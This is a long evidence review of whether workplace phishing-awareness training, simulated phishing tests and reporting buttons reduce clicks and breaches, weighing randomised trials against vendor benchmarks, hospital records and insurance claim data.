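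Training may have helped with the most deceptive emails. Its effect on the emails that the company's security staff had rated hardest was nine to ten percentage points more favourable than its effect on easier ones. Rozema and Davis are rightly cautious about this result. Only about 170 people in the control group would have received a hard email, so ten clicks more or fewer would have moved their click rate by six points. Training also appeared to increase clicks on easy emails, which is hard to explain except as noise.

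Many employers reserve compulsory training for people who keep clicking, and the evidence on this is weaker still. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found no significant benefit from requiring training for staff who failed again after a warning, but the trial had too few repeat failures to show whether the training helped. In the group the researchers examined, only 21 people had failed twice or more, and two of them (10%) failed a third time, compared with ten of 40 (25%) in the control group. A useful course might produce a gap of that size, but with so few people chance could produce it too.

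Ho and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Gordon and colleagues of a compulsory course for US healthcare staff who had failed at least five simulations in two years. After the course, these staff still clicked more than their colleagues. They had also clicked more before it, so the comparison doesn't show whether the course helped.

### Were the programmes simply poor?

People who sell or run training often reply that these trials tested poor programmes. *Consistent Cybersecurity Awareness Training Cuts Phishing Risk in Half* (2026), an article by the training vendor NINJIO, argues that training works if it is continuous and includes coaching tailored to each person. The researchers partly agree. In *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, an article by the university's news service, Ho's co-author Ariana Mirian said that trainings "in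 their current form, are not effective", which leaves open whether better training could work.

The objection is that employers trained too rarely, let staff skip the lesson, and used bad material. Each criticism is stronger for some trials than for others.

| Trial | How often | Could staff skip the teaching? | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Monthly emails for eight months | Yes, except the yearly course | Vendor's pages, two of the four adapted to the email |
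| Lain and colleagues | Eight emails in 15 months | Yes | Vendor's page, video and quizzes |
| *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | Three emails in about six weeks | Yes, until a second failure in some groups | Vendor's page, video and quizzes |
| Rozema and Davis | One course, one test | No | Vendor's videos, with exercises for half the trained staff |
| Baillon and colleagues | One fake email, three infographics or both | Yes | Short emails and infographics |

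The programme that Lain and colleagues studied, which ran every two months, and the single course in Rozema and Davis's trial can fairly be criticised as too infrequent. That criticism does not apply well to UC San Diego Health, which sent its emails monthly, as the US health department recommends. A defender of training could still argue for weekly reminders, but no trial has tested them, and the trial with the most closely spaced emails lasted only about six weeks.

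The strongest of the three objections is that staff could skip the lesson, since it applies to both of the largest trials of embedded training. Only Rozema and Davis's trial addresses it directly, and its control group was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The data from UC San Diego Health don't suggest that more time on the lessons would have helped, because among people who had seen at least one lesson, those who spent longer on them were no less likely to click later. Many employers also use voluntary lessons, so a trial of them is a fair test of what those employers are paying for.

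The training material in these trials seems no worse than much of what the industry sells. UC San Diego Health took its pages from the library of Proofpoint, a large vendor. In Lain and colleagues' trial, a specialist company built the page, following published research on how to teach people about phishing.

Better teaching material might help more, but the evidence for this is modest so far. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* compared 17 campaigns at a university, each with its own teaching page. After adjusting for how prone each person was to clicking, it estimated that people who clicked and saw a page became between 1.4 and 7.1 points *more* likely to click next time. The increase was close to zero when the page appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb and also urged people to report. It was slightly larger when the page marked the clues in the email. The study found no sign that even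 the best pages reduced clicking.

The study also wasn't randomised. Each page had its own lure, and the pages with emotional appeals mostly came late in the programme, so something else may have changed in the meantime. The paper also reviews a more encouraging 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues, in which people who learned to pause and think about an email did better than both people who learned rules and people who had no training.

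NINJIO supports personal coaching partly with the figure that 70% of employees who failed a simulation did not repeat the mistake after being coached. That figure means little without knowing how many would have repeated it without coaching. In the control group of *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 68.5% of people who failed did not fail again, although the company told them nothing. They faced at most two more tests, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most people who fail once don't quickly fail again even if their employer does nothing. NINJIO's other main figure, a halving of the click rate in a year, is measured against the same staff at the start of the programme, not against an untrained group.

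Eran Toch of Tel Aviv University reports that simulated phishing worked in a series of experiments on about 5,000 employees. Ho and colleagues object that the study had no true untrained control group, so employees may have done better because the later emails were easier to spot.

In a hospital trial reported in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 830 healthcare staff to one of two questionnaires instead of giving them a lesson. One was meant to make people uncomfortable about any gap between their security beliefs and their behaviour. Only 40 people completed that version, and 42 completed the ordinary one. The first group clicked less on a later fake email, but the difference was not significant, and a trial this small could not have detected a realistic effect. Nobody has yet run a large randomised trial of live, individual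 coaching. Ho and colleagues accept that such coaching might work much better than web pages, if an employer could afford it.

A better defense of training is that most of these trials included no completely untrained people. The control group at UC San Diego Health still took the yearly course. Lain and colleagues' partner company was already running simulated phishing when their trial began, and the company in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* trained its staff when they joined and every year after that. These trials therefore measure the effect of a little more training on people who have already had some. A person's first course may provide most of the benefit.

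The evidence on forgetting suggests that the benefit of security training fades within months, which counts against the idea that it still protects staff years later. But no trial has tested this directly. To do so, an employer would have to excuse some staff from all security training for several years, which is difficult because rules require the training.

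## Before-and-after figures and long-run click records

Training vendors' click records start earlier in a programme than the randomized trials did. KnowBe4, which wrote UC San Diego Health's yearly course, publishes annual figures on how often its customers' staff click, starting from before their first KnowBe4 lesson. In its *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), the rate falls from 33.2% before training to 4.2% after a year. That drop is 29 points, whereas Ho and colleagues found a gap of 1.7 points between trained staff and a control group.

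### Who KnowBe4 counts

KnowBe4's measure, the "Phish-prone Percentage", is the share of people who click a link in a simulated phishing message or do something else it asks, such as entering login details. KnowBe4 (2026) drew this year's figures from 42 million simulated messages to 14.8 million people at 64,000 organisations. The company's press release reported a one-year improvement of 79%, but this is the fall from the 90-day figure, and the fall from the starting point is 87%.

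The method descriptions in KnowBe4 (2023) and KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025) show that the figures for each point in time cover a different set of people.

| Point | 2026 figure | Whose results count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.2% | Staff who have not yet completed any KnowBe4 training |
| 90 days | 20.1% | Staff who have completed a first course, on tests in the following 90 days |
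| One year | 4.2% | Staff who completed training at least a year ago, on their most recent test |

The staff counted in the 33.2% figure may have had training from another vendor or an earlier employer. The one-year figure leaves out anyone who never finished a course or left within the year.

A second KnowBe4 analysis gives a much smaller improvement. *Data Confirms Value of Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing*, a 2023 company white paper by Grimes and Kraemer, compared the first and latest tests of 32.6 million people. The failure rate fell by about a third, from 12.8% to 8.2%. In KnowBe4's benchmarking report for the same year, it fell by more than four-fifths, from 33.2% to 5.4%.

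Part of the gap may come from how KnowBe4 counts. In 2023 it wrote that the starting figure covers "any time a user has failed" a test before completing training, while the one-year figure covers only the last test. If the starting figure is the share of people who failed at least once, it rises with each extra test given before training. Someone with a 12.8% chance of failing each test has a 34% chance of failing at least one of three. However, the 2025 edition describes the starting point as a single simulation, so KnowBe4 may not count this way. The white paper could also understate the improvement, because it includes recent joiners, who have had little time to improve.

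### What else could lower the rate

Easier lures alone could lower click rates as much as KnowBe4 reported, since click rates at UC San Diego Health differed by up to 29 points between lures. Grimes and Kraemer counted every test the same, however hard it was. They argue that this hides some of the improvement, because KnowBe4 advises customers to make tests harder as staff get better, but they don't show how many customers follow that advice.

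In their own data, the failure rate depended heavily on the choice of lure. Staff failed 7.1% of the tests that KnowBe4's software picked to suit each person, but only 2.7% of those that administrators chose or the system drew at random. Both sets came from the same 19,475 templates.

Staff turnover also lowers the click rate if careless people are more likely to leave or to skip the course. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 click half the time and 800 click a tenth of the time, for an overall click rate of 18%. If half of the careless group leaves or never finishes the training, the rate among the remaining 900 is 14.4%, although nobody's behavior has changed. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of an 87% fall.

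The white paper also leaves out customers that cancelled, because it covers only active, paying accounts. Employers whose staff kept failing might be more likely to cancel, but so might employers with good results, if they decide they no longer need the service.

Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. After a year of simulations, they may know the usual stories and the look of the fake login pages, and colleagues warn each other. They then click on fewer tests but may be as vulnerable as before to a real attacker, whose message looks different. This problem doesn't show up in click records, which contain only tests. Grimes and Kraemer acknowledge that the best evidence would compare customers with non-customers in real attacks, and that they had no data on non-customers. Their later paper, *Effective Security Awareness Training Really Does Reduce Breaches* (2025), examined breaches.

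The best evidence in the white paper is that staff who got more tests improved more.

| How often staff got a test | People | Failed first test | Failed latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly or more | 0.2 million | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Every two weeks | 2.0 million | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| Monthly | 6.0 million | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| Every two months | 9.6 million | 12.3% | 6.7% |
| Quarterly | 4.8 million | 13.3% | 8.9% |
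| Less than quarterly | 10.0 million | 13.9% | 11.5% |

Effective testing would produce a steady pattern like this, but the groups already differed on the first test, before testing frequency could have had any effect. Employers that test weekly probably care more about security in other ways too. Members of the weekly group had also received about 128 tests each, compared with about four in the least-tested group, so they had by far the most practice at spotting a simulation.

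Grimes and Kraemer dismiss the independent studies that found little benefit as small and short, and say they either didn't follow best practice or didn't make clear that they had. Their own data set of nearly 500 million tests removes almost all the error from chance, but not the distortion from turnover, easier lures or familiarity with the tests, which affects a large data set as much as a small one. They also say they can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the tests, because a failed test often led to compulsory training. Even so, the trade press reports the figures as the effect of training. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* said that educating staff can cut the rate by 80%.

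### Records from outside the training industry

Hospitals, which don't sell training, have recorded a similar fall in click rates. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* (Gordon, Wright and colleagues, 2019) covers 95 campaigns and almost three million simulated emails from six institutions between 2011 and 2018. The median click rate was 25.1% in an institution's first five campaigns, 17.9% in its sixth to tenth and 13.4% after that.

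Some of this fall occurs because the groups include different institutions. Only three of the six institutions ran more than ten campaigns, so all the results in the last group come from them. The institution with the highest median click rate, 30.7%, ran only five campaigns, so it appears only in the first group. A vendor's reported click rate would also fall if its worst-performing customers left.

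Gordon and colleagues adjusted for this by including the institution in their statistical model, along with the year, season and broad type of lure. The odds of a click after ten campaigns were still a third of the odds in the first five (odds ratio 0.335, interval 0.282 to 0.398). Starting from 25%, that would mean a click rate of about 10%. So dropouts don't explain the improvement, but easier lures within each type might, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no measure of difficulty. They also couldn't link one person's results over time, so they couldn't tell whether people had learned or the staff had changed.

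*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* followed more than 1,300 individuals at 20 companies in one European group during 2024, each of whom received up to ten simulated emails. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* attributes the halving to compulsory training, but all 30 groups of staff had the same training, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. The researchers assigned staff to the groups at random only to send colleagues different emails and make it harder for them to warn each other. The lures made a large difference here too. A fake request from HR to update personal details, sent to 23 groups, worked on 10.8% of recipients, while a fake Google Drive notice sent to 24 groups worked on 1.8%. A fairer test would have delayed the training for a few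 randomly chosen groups, or at least compared the same lure early and late in the year.

The researchers also report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, and they credit the immediate feedback. Their own breakdown gives 65%, since 35.5% of staff failed at least once and 23% failed exactly once. Like NINJIO's 70%, these figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. On average, 5.1% of the emails led to a failure. If everyone had that same chance of failing on each of ten emails, and nobody learned anything, about 78% of the people who failed would have failed only once. The real share was lower, probably because some people are more prone to clicking than others.

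In the study, new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, so they were at least three times as likely to fail as their colleagues. They had all just passed the company's introductory course, which was required to use its internal systems. That counts against the idea that a first course provides most of the protection. Experience with simulated phishing may have protected the longer-serving staff, or they may have known what a genuine company email looked like.

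*Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) reports the Israeli experiments that Ho and colleagues criticised for having no untrained group. A financial institution sent simulated phishing emails to all of its roughly 4,700 staff in July 2021, October 2021 and January 2022. Staff received written guidance before the second and third rounds. Clicking fell and reporting rose over the three rounds.

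The choice of emails may explain part of that fall. Hillman and colleagues found that staff clicked more on emails that used their names and matched their interests. About two-thirds of the emails in the first round were personalised this way, compared with about one-third in the third round.

Hillman and colleagues also tested whether guidance works better just before an attack. In the second round, 76 people at three branches received it 2, 7 or 14 days beforehand, while everyone else had received it more than 60 days earlier. The third round added 142 people at six more branches. The timing made no significant difference, but branches of about 25 people are too small to show one. In the first round, before anyone had received the guidance, click rates ranged from 12% to 34% across branches, about the spread chance alone would produce.

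### Why the same people click again

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* is the most careful analysis of records like these. It follows 19,341 university faculty and staff, who received an average of ten simulated phishing emails each between June 2016 and February 2020. The published rates imply that about 29% of people clicked on the first email but only about 11% clicked on later ones. The drop resembles KnowBe4's curve and has the same problem, because the first and later emails used different lures.

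Of the people who had clicked on the previous email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of everyone else. The researchers asked how much of this gap comes from lasting differences between people, and how much from the click itself and the training page that follows.

Comparing each person with their own average is a misleading way to separate the two. Suppose someone clicks on two of ten emails, entirely at random. If the latest email was one of the two, only one click remains among the other nine, so the chance of a click on the next email is 11%. If it wasn't, two clicks remain, and the chance is 22%. This difference comes only from the arithmetic, but it looks as if the person learned from the click. Applied to the university's records, this method gave a fall of 8.8 points after a click. A security team could easily mistake such a fall for proof that its training works.

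The researchers used two other methods. The first deals with a person's changing record of past clicks and reports, which affects both whether they click now and whether they click later. It gives each observation a weight:

weight = (chance of what the person did, given their job and department) ÷ (the same chance, given their past record as well)

Suppose a person has a 10% chance of clicking based on their job but a 30% chance based on their record. If they click, they count as a third of a person (0.10 ÷ 0.30). If they don't, they count as about 1.3 people (0.90 ÷ 0.70). The researchers multiplied these weights over each person's successive emails and capped the extreme values. In the weighted data, a person's past record no longer predicts whether they click.

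The second method accounts for lasting differences between people. Its statistical model includes a level of proneness to clicking for each person, which nobody can observe directly. The model estimates it from information such as whether they clicked on their first email, how many emails they received and which department they work in.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Increase in the chance of clicking on the next email after a click |
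|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Past record | 9.8 points |
| Lasting differences | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Adjusting for both gives a larger figure than adjusting for lasting differences alone because standard software can't combine the weights with a separate term for each person. The combined estimate keeps the clues but drops the personal term, so any proneness that the clues miss looks like an effect of the last click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* therefore treats 7.1 points as an upper limit and 1.4 as a lower one.

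The wide range reflects a choice between methods, so more data of the same kind would not narrow it much. The lower limit isn't strict, because the weights reduced the estimate when the researchers used them alone and might also have brought the 1.4 down a little.

The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, but this depends on where in the range the true figure falls. Those differences explain almost nine-tenths of the 11.6-point gap if the figure is 1.4 points, but only about two-fifths if it is 7.1.

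Neither figure measures the effect of training, because everyone who clicked saw a training page and nobody else did. The records therefore can't show how clickers would have behaved later without the page. Falling for an email might make a person more careless, and the page might partly correct that. The page might equally have made things worse, as Lain and colleagues suspected at their Swiss partner company. Finding out requires a control group of clickers who see no page, like the one at UC San Diego Health.

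The researchers favour the second explanation. They suggest that people who click and then see a friendly page learn that clicking has no consequences. As evidence, they note that people who spent 20 seconds or more on the page had an increase of 8.0 points, compared with 6.9 points for those who closed it within ten seconds or left it open until it timed out. The gap is small, and people chose how long to stay, so it may only mean that the two groups already differed.

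The increase was 6.2 points after a plain page, 1.3 points after a page that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, and only 0.1 points after a page that also urged people to report.

The lures may explain this, because the emotional pages appeared only after lures that played on curiosity, and people who fell for those were less likely to click again whichever page they saw. The figures also come from the method that gave an overall effect of 7.1 points. If the true effect is nearer 1.4 points, there was much less of it for better pages to remove.

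The similarity of the two emails also mattered. The researchers recorded whether each lure used authority, urgency, money, curiosity or a reference to the university itself. A click on one email raised the chance of a click on the next by 4.1 points when the two shared none of these features, and by 11.1 points when they shared all of them. The researchers suggest that a familiar type of lure triggers the same habit. But a person who always falls for urgent requests would produce the same pattern, and adjusting for how prone people are to click in general would not remove it.

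The university's security team wanted stiffer penalties for people who kept clicking. The researchers think a list of repeat clickers mostly identifies a lasting high-risk group. They think this group needs technical protection or a change in how they work more than another lesson. Either approach would leave out most of the people who click. Recent clickers are more likely to click again, but people who haven't clicked recently far outnumber them, so about three-quarters of the clicks on a typical email came from people who had not clicked on the previous one.

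## Reporting suspicious messages, and what training costs in time and trust

Even if an employer can't predict who will click on a phishing email, it can find out about the email quickly if somebody reports it. An employee who reports the email instead of just deleting it can protect everyone else who received it, not only their own account.

Rozema and Davis describe how reporting worked at their financial technology company. An employee presses the "Report Phish" button, which sends the message to the security team. Once analysts confirm that it is phishing, they find and delete similar messages, including ones that people have not yet seen, and block the sender. If someone has already typed a password into the fake site, the team can secure the account before the attacker does much damage.

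### How fast and how accurate reports are

The best evidence on reporting comes from the ETH Zurich trial in which trained staff clicked more than untrained staff. Lain and colleagues had their partner company add a reporting button to the email program of about 21,000 employees, including everyone in the trial. Participants reported 9.4% of the fake phishing emails. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22%, and people who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop staff, reported 7.6%.

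About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. How soon the first report arrives depends on how many people receive the email. Lain and colleagues estimate that an email to 100 employees would bring 8 to 25 reports, and that at least one would very likely arrive within five minutes. The chance of that is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with 8.

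The table below applies the company's rates to attacks of two sizes, assuming that people decide independently and that 35% of reports arrive within half an hour.

| Who receives the email | Chance of a report within 5 minutes | Chance of a report within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 employees of all kinds | 17% | 49% |
| 20 office workers | 36% | 80% |
| 100 employees of all kinds | 61% | 96% |
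| 100 office workers | 89% | Over 99% |

At least one employee would almost certainly report a mass mailing within half an hour. An attacker who writes to 20 people has about an even chance of going unreported for that long, and one who writes to a single person can be reported only by that person. The researchers sent their fake messages at random times, so they had to infer how quickly staff would react to a real mass mailing.

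It also matters whether the first report reaches the security team before the first person clicks. Rozema and Davis compared the timing for each lure in each of their three groups, and they say that the report came first in 36% to 55% of these combinations, whether or not the staff had training. That is roughly what chance would produce. In their trial 10.4% of people clicked and 9.6% reported, so if clickers and reporters were equally quick, a report would come first 48% of the time.

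Their more detailed breakdown does not fit that range. Among 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, a report came first for 67% of lures in the untrained group, 75% in the group with videos and a quiz, and 29% in the group that also did exercises. With so few lures, these differences are not statistically significant and don't show that exercises make reporting slower. When a report did come first, it came a median of about 30 minutes before the first click. An analyst could easily miss that window, so Rozema and Davis think messages have to be removed automatically.

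Fast reporting is little help if false alarms overwhelm the security team. Lain and colleagues found that 68% of reports were accurate, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. Those figures seem to include reports of the company's own simulated phishing emails, which made up about 60% of everything staff reported. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam, so only 18% concerned anything malicious. Even so, the reports created little work for the IT department. Software checked every reported email more strictly than the ordinary mail filter does, and the department had to decide only 689 cases in 15 months, or about 1.5 a day.

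Reporting also did not slow over the 15 months, although 90% of the employees who reported anything reported six emails or fewer. In the last five months, employees reported real phishing 918 times. By searching for similar messages, the researchers linked these reports to 252 phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, and to another 1,534 emails with malware attached. They concluded that reports would have caught these attacks soon after they began, but they did not measure how many employees would have clicked before the security team could act.

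People who fall for a phishing email rarely report it. Among participants who entered login details or enabled a macro, and who saw no teaching page, only 6% reported the email straight afterwards. The security team needs these reports most, because they show which passwords to cancel. The other 94% may not have realised their mistake, or may have kept quiet about it. Almost all who did report ticked the box admitting that they had opened the link or attachment.

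### What makes people report

Training has not clearly raised reporting. Both courses in Rozema and Davis's trial taught employees to use the reporting button, but trained staff were barely more likely than the control group to report the fake email. By a rough calculation, the true effect is between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 3.5. Training might help a little, but it did not come close to doubling the reporting rate.

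An easy-to-use reporting button may matter more, though none of these trials compared staff who had one with staff who didn't. The ETH group's partner company gave its button to 6,300 employees outside the trial, and about a quarter of them reported at least one email. Among the trial's participants, who were also sent eight fake emails, the share was 29%. The two groups may differ in other ways, but many people will use a button even if nobody tests them. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) found that 18% of staff at a manufacturing company reported a fake email soon after the company introduced a one-click button.

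The evidence for feedback is somewhat better. Lain and colleagues' partner company told a random half of the participants the result of every report they made. The other half heard back only when they had reported a harmless email. People who learned that they had caught a phishing email reported more emails in total, but the effect was small (the test result implies a *d* of about 0.17).

The comparison was not fully random either. The researchers moved people who had reported only harmless emails into the group without positive feedback, which made that group look less active. Judging by the group sizes, this affected only around a hundred of the 4,247 people, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

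In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, offering chocolates as a reward did not increase reporting. This was a weak test, because only a few of the 25 people interviewed had noticed the offer. But almost all the interviewees said it would not have influenced them, and one objected to rewarding people "for doing the right thing".

### What the programmes cost

The price of a phishing simulation doesn't include the staff time it takes. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with more than 30,000 employees, which they call TruckCorp, while it chose a supplier. This took 14 months and an estimated 1,794.5 working hours, worth €54,245, not counting the price of the product or the cost of running it. The project team did most of the work, but lawyers, mail administrators and employee representatives also had to take part.

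€54,245 is less than two euros per employee for a company of that size, which is too little to be a reason to skip simulations. Employees' time costs far more. An hour-long yearly course for 30,000 people would cost €750,000 at €25 an hour, one of the rates Brunken and colleagues used. One extra minute a day checking email would take the same people 110,000 hours over 220 working days, which would cost about €2.75 million at the same rate.

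Brunken and colleagues cite an older argument by Cormac Herley that if users spent even a minute a day reading web addresses, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. They accept that the threat has changed since then. An average across all users is also a poor guide for a company with unusually valuable secrets, because it has more to lose.

The security team has to do more work too. TruckCorp had abandoned an earlier programme during testing because about 500 test users produced roughly 500 false alarms a month, which staff had to process by hand. One manager feared 10,000 or more if the programme reached all 22,500 intended recipients. The ETH group's partner company avoided this problem with its sorting software, and TruckCorp made automatic sorting one of its main criteria when it tried again.

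Phishing simulations can also weaken an organisation's other defences. Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm, in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, point out that the organisation may have to loosen its mail filter to let the simulated emails through, and a broad exception can let in real phishing as well. If the filter would normally have stopped the simulated emails, the click rate also overstates the danger. At TruckCorp the filters would have blocked them, so the team had to change the sender addresses.

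### Stress, and what staff like about the tests

Volkamer and colleagues are more worried about trust. An organisation may think it is testing its resilience, while its employees feel that it is testing them and judging them inadequate. In a news item from CASA, a security research cluster at Ruhr University Bochum, Sasse describes the campaigns as management attacking its own employees. Volkamer argues in IT Pro's *How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff* that people whose employer tricks them by email will wonder where else it is tricking them.

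These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements. CREST notes that critics say simulated phishing undermines trust and reduces reporting in the long run, and that some of these claims "have not been directly tested".

Schöps and colleagues did measure stress. In January 2023 the manufacturing company sent each of its more than 16,000 employees one of three fake emails, without announcing the campaign. 4,520 employees clicked and 3,034 pressed the report button. The researchers immediately invited both groups to fill in a questionnaire, but only 408 people did.

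| Average answer | People who clicked (309) | People who reported (99) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now, from 1 to 10 | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day, from 1 to 10 | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in handling phishing, from 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 4.10 |

People who clicked were no more stressed than on an ordinary working day, while those who reported were much calmer than usual. Most of the two-point gap in current stress that the researchers emphasise therefore seems to come from the satisfaction of catching a phishing email. When asked directly, though, people who had clicked said they were slightly more stressed than before, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

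An average can hide a few bad reactions. One person who clicked wrote that they now felt "worthless within the company", and four of the 21 employees the researchers interviewed had been angry after clicking. One complained about receiving a fake message on the first day back from the Christmas holidays.

The lower confidence of people who clicked is harder to interpret, because unconfident people may be more likely to click. However, 18 of the 196 clickers who answered the open questions said, without being asked, that the test had lowered their confidence. Schöps and colleagues see this as a harm, since people who trust their own ability tend to behave more securely. Two interviewees thought it was a benefit, because overconfident people are careless.

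Staff were much more positive about the tests than the critics would predict. Among the 268 people who gave usable answers to the open questions, 84% called the tests effective, including 82% of those who had just clicked. All 21 interviewees approved of the campaign, and 11 wanted more frequent tests. Some had seen attacks shut down other organisations, and some liked practising without consequences. The volunteers in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* were also mostly positive, and one was glad to have made the mistake in a test rather than in a real attack.

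These people chose to take part, and at the manufacturing company only 5.4% of those who had clicked on or reported a message answered the questionnaire. Some may have felt obliged to praise their employer, and their belief that the tests work is not evidence that they do. But their answers are some evidence against the idea that simulated phishing usually turns a workforce against its security team.

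The choice of lure probably has a large effect on how much employees resent phishing tests. At TruckCorp, some managers objected to "attacking" colleagues and to faking internal emails. The vendors replied that real attackers would not hold back, and most of the project team agreed. But the team eventually gave in and left out lures such as promised bonuses and new data protection policies. Rozema and Davis also avoided distressing stories, such as a family emergency. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues had to cancel a fake message from its chief executive because it caused confusion.

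Milder lures make a phishing test less realistic, because attackers can still use the stories that the employer leaves out. The test becomes a worse measure of how many people an attacker could fool, but it may work just as well as a reminder that phishing exists.

### Blame and silence

The NCSC wants organisations to have a clear way to report and to give useful feedback. It also wants a no-blame culture, because employees who fear for their jobs will not report their mistakes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agency Wants Fresh Approach to Combat Phishing*, the agency still thinks it is worth training users to spot suspicious links, partly because they will then flag suspicious emails.

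Its advice conflicts with one of the more successful measures in the randomised trials. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a warning email copied to the employee's manager reduced repeat failures about as well as a lesson did. The researchers tested whether chocolates affected reporting, but not whether the warnings did. Such a warning might stop some people from clicking and others from admitting that they had clicked. An employer that counts only clicks would not notice if fewer people reported their mistakes.

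One interviewee at the manufacturing company thought it was "a little bit mean" to have employees worry about the boss finding out, but useful because it made people more careful. Volkamer and colleagues condemn a harsher version of this idea, in which an organisation runs a campaign so that it can later blame a breach on the employee who fell for the attack. TruckCorp's security team wanted to know who clicked so that it could give them extra training, but that conflicted with data protection rules, and one of the vendors refused to identify individuals to its customers.

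None of these studies measured how much blame reduces reporting. But a single unreported mistake can leave an attacker with a working password, so it seems sensible to assume that blame does discourage reporting and to keep punishment out of the programme.

Tests can also discourage reporting even when they carry no threat. Eight of the 21 interviewees at the manufacturing company thought colleagues should not talk about a campaign while it was running, because warnings would spoil the exercise. Schöps and colleagues worry that employees who mistake a real attack for a test will not warn anyone. One employee in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* believed all phishing emails at work were tests, and another had opened two emails despite being certain they were bad.

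*Content, Nudges and Incentives* suggests replacing some of the deceptive tests with drills, which are emails labeled as fake phishing that ask the recipient to report them. Drills would remind people of the threat and teach them to use the reporting button without tricking anyone. They would not show how many people a real attacker could fool, so an employer that wants that number would still need some unannounced tests.

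## Studies that count breaches instead of clicks

Few studies check whether organisations that train their staff have fewer breaches. Those that do mostly report a benefit, often a far larger one than the randomised trials imply. None of them assigned training at random, and much of the gap probably comes from other differences between the organisations.

### Why the comparison is hard

Since almost no employer has enough breaches for a trial, researchers compare whole organisations, many of which don't disclose their breaches. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite a survey of security leaders in the US, the UK and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report a data breach. A firm that trains its staff may also notice more of its breaches, and so look worse than a firm that misses them.

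Well-run firms cause the opposite problem, which statisticians call confounding. A company that trains its staff every month probably also updates its software promptly and checks its logs, so it would have fewer breaches even if the training did nothing.

Firms also buy security because they have been attacked, which is reverse causation. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this. It paired each of 102 US organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack (criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) in 2019 or 2020 with an organisation of similar size in the same industry that had disclosed no attack. In 2018 the two groups had almost the same number of security products, 2.43 and 2.46 on average. By 2022 the attacked firms had 6.51 and the others 5.11. The 2022 gap could be due to chance, but the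 attacked firms had also spread their spending over significantly more kinds of protection.

A survey of these firms taken only in 2022 would have shown that the better-protected ones were those with a history of attacks. Hajizada and colleagues tracked security products, not training, but a firm that has just lost its files to a phishing email has an obvious reason to start training too. Reverse causation therefore tends to make training look less effective than it is, while confounding tends to make it look more effective.

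### Insurance claims

The figure that defenders of training can most fairly quote comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which the insurance broking group published in 2023. Its clients fill in a long questionnaire about their security. The company matched the answers to a year of US insurance claims, from November 2020 to November 2021, and gave each question a "signal strength":

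signal strength = share of firms answering "no" that had a claim ÷ share of firms answering "yes" that had a claim

A score above 1 means that firms with the control had fewer claims. Running phishing tests on staff at least once a year scored 1.76, the sixth highest. Claims include notices that firms sent their insurers about events that caused no insured loss.

The report doesn't give the two shares behind the 1.76, but its other figures imply them. Overall, 9.6% of firms had a claim, and 89% ran phishing tests. If *x* is the claim rate among firms that ran tests, then

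0.89*x* + 0.11 × 1.76*x* = 9.6%

so *x* is 8.9%, and the rate among firms that ran no tests is 15.6%. Firms that tested their staff were 43% less likely to have a claim.

Marsh McLennan analyzed each control separately, without accounting for what else a firm did. A made-up example shows how much that matters. Suppose phishing tests have no effect. Four-fifths of firms are well run; they have a 7% chance of a claim, and 95% of them test their staff. The rest are badly run; they have a 20% chance of a claim, and 65% of them test. Overall, 9.6% of firms then have a claim and 89% run tests, as in the real data. The tests would have a signal strength of 1.7 despite having no effect.

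The real firms did differ in other ways, starting with their industry.

| Industry | Firms that run phishing tests | Firms with a claim or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 91% | 7.0% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 88% | 7.7% |
| Retail and wholesale | 85% | 8.5% |
| Education | 74% | 18.8% |

The less testing an industry in the table did, the more claims it had. But education also lagged on other controls. Only 63% of its organisations had advanced security software on their computers, compared with 78% to 83% in the other three industries. Schools and universities also have to let large numbers of students onto their networks.

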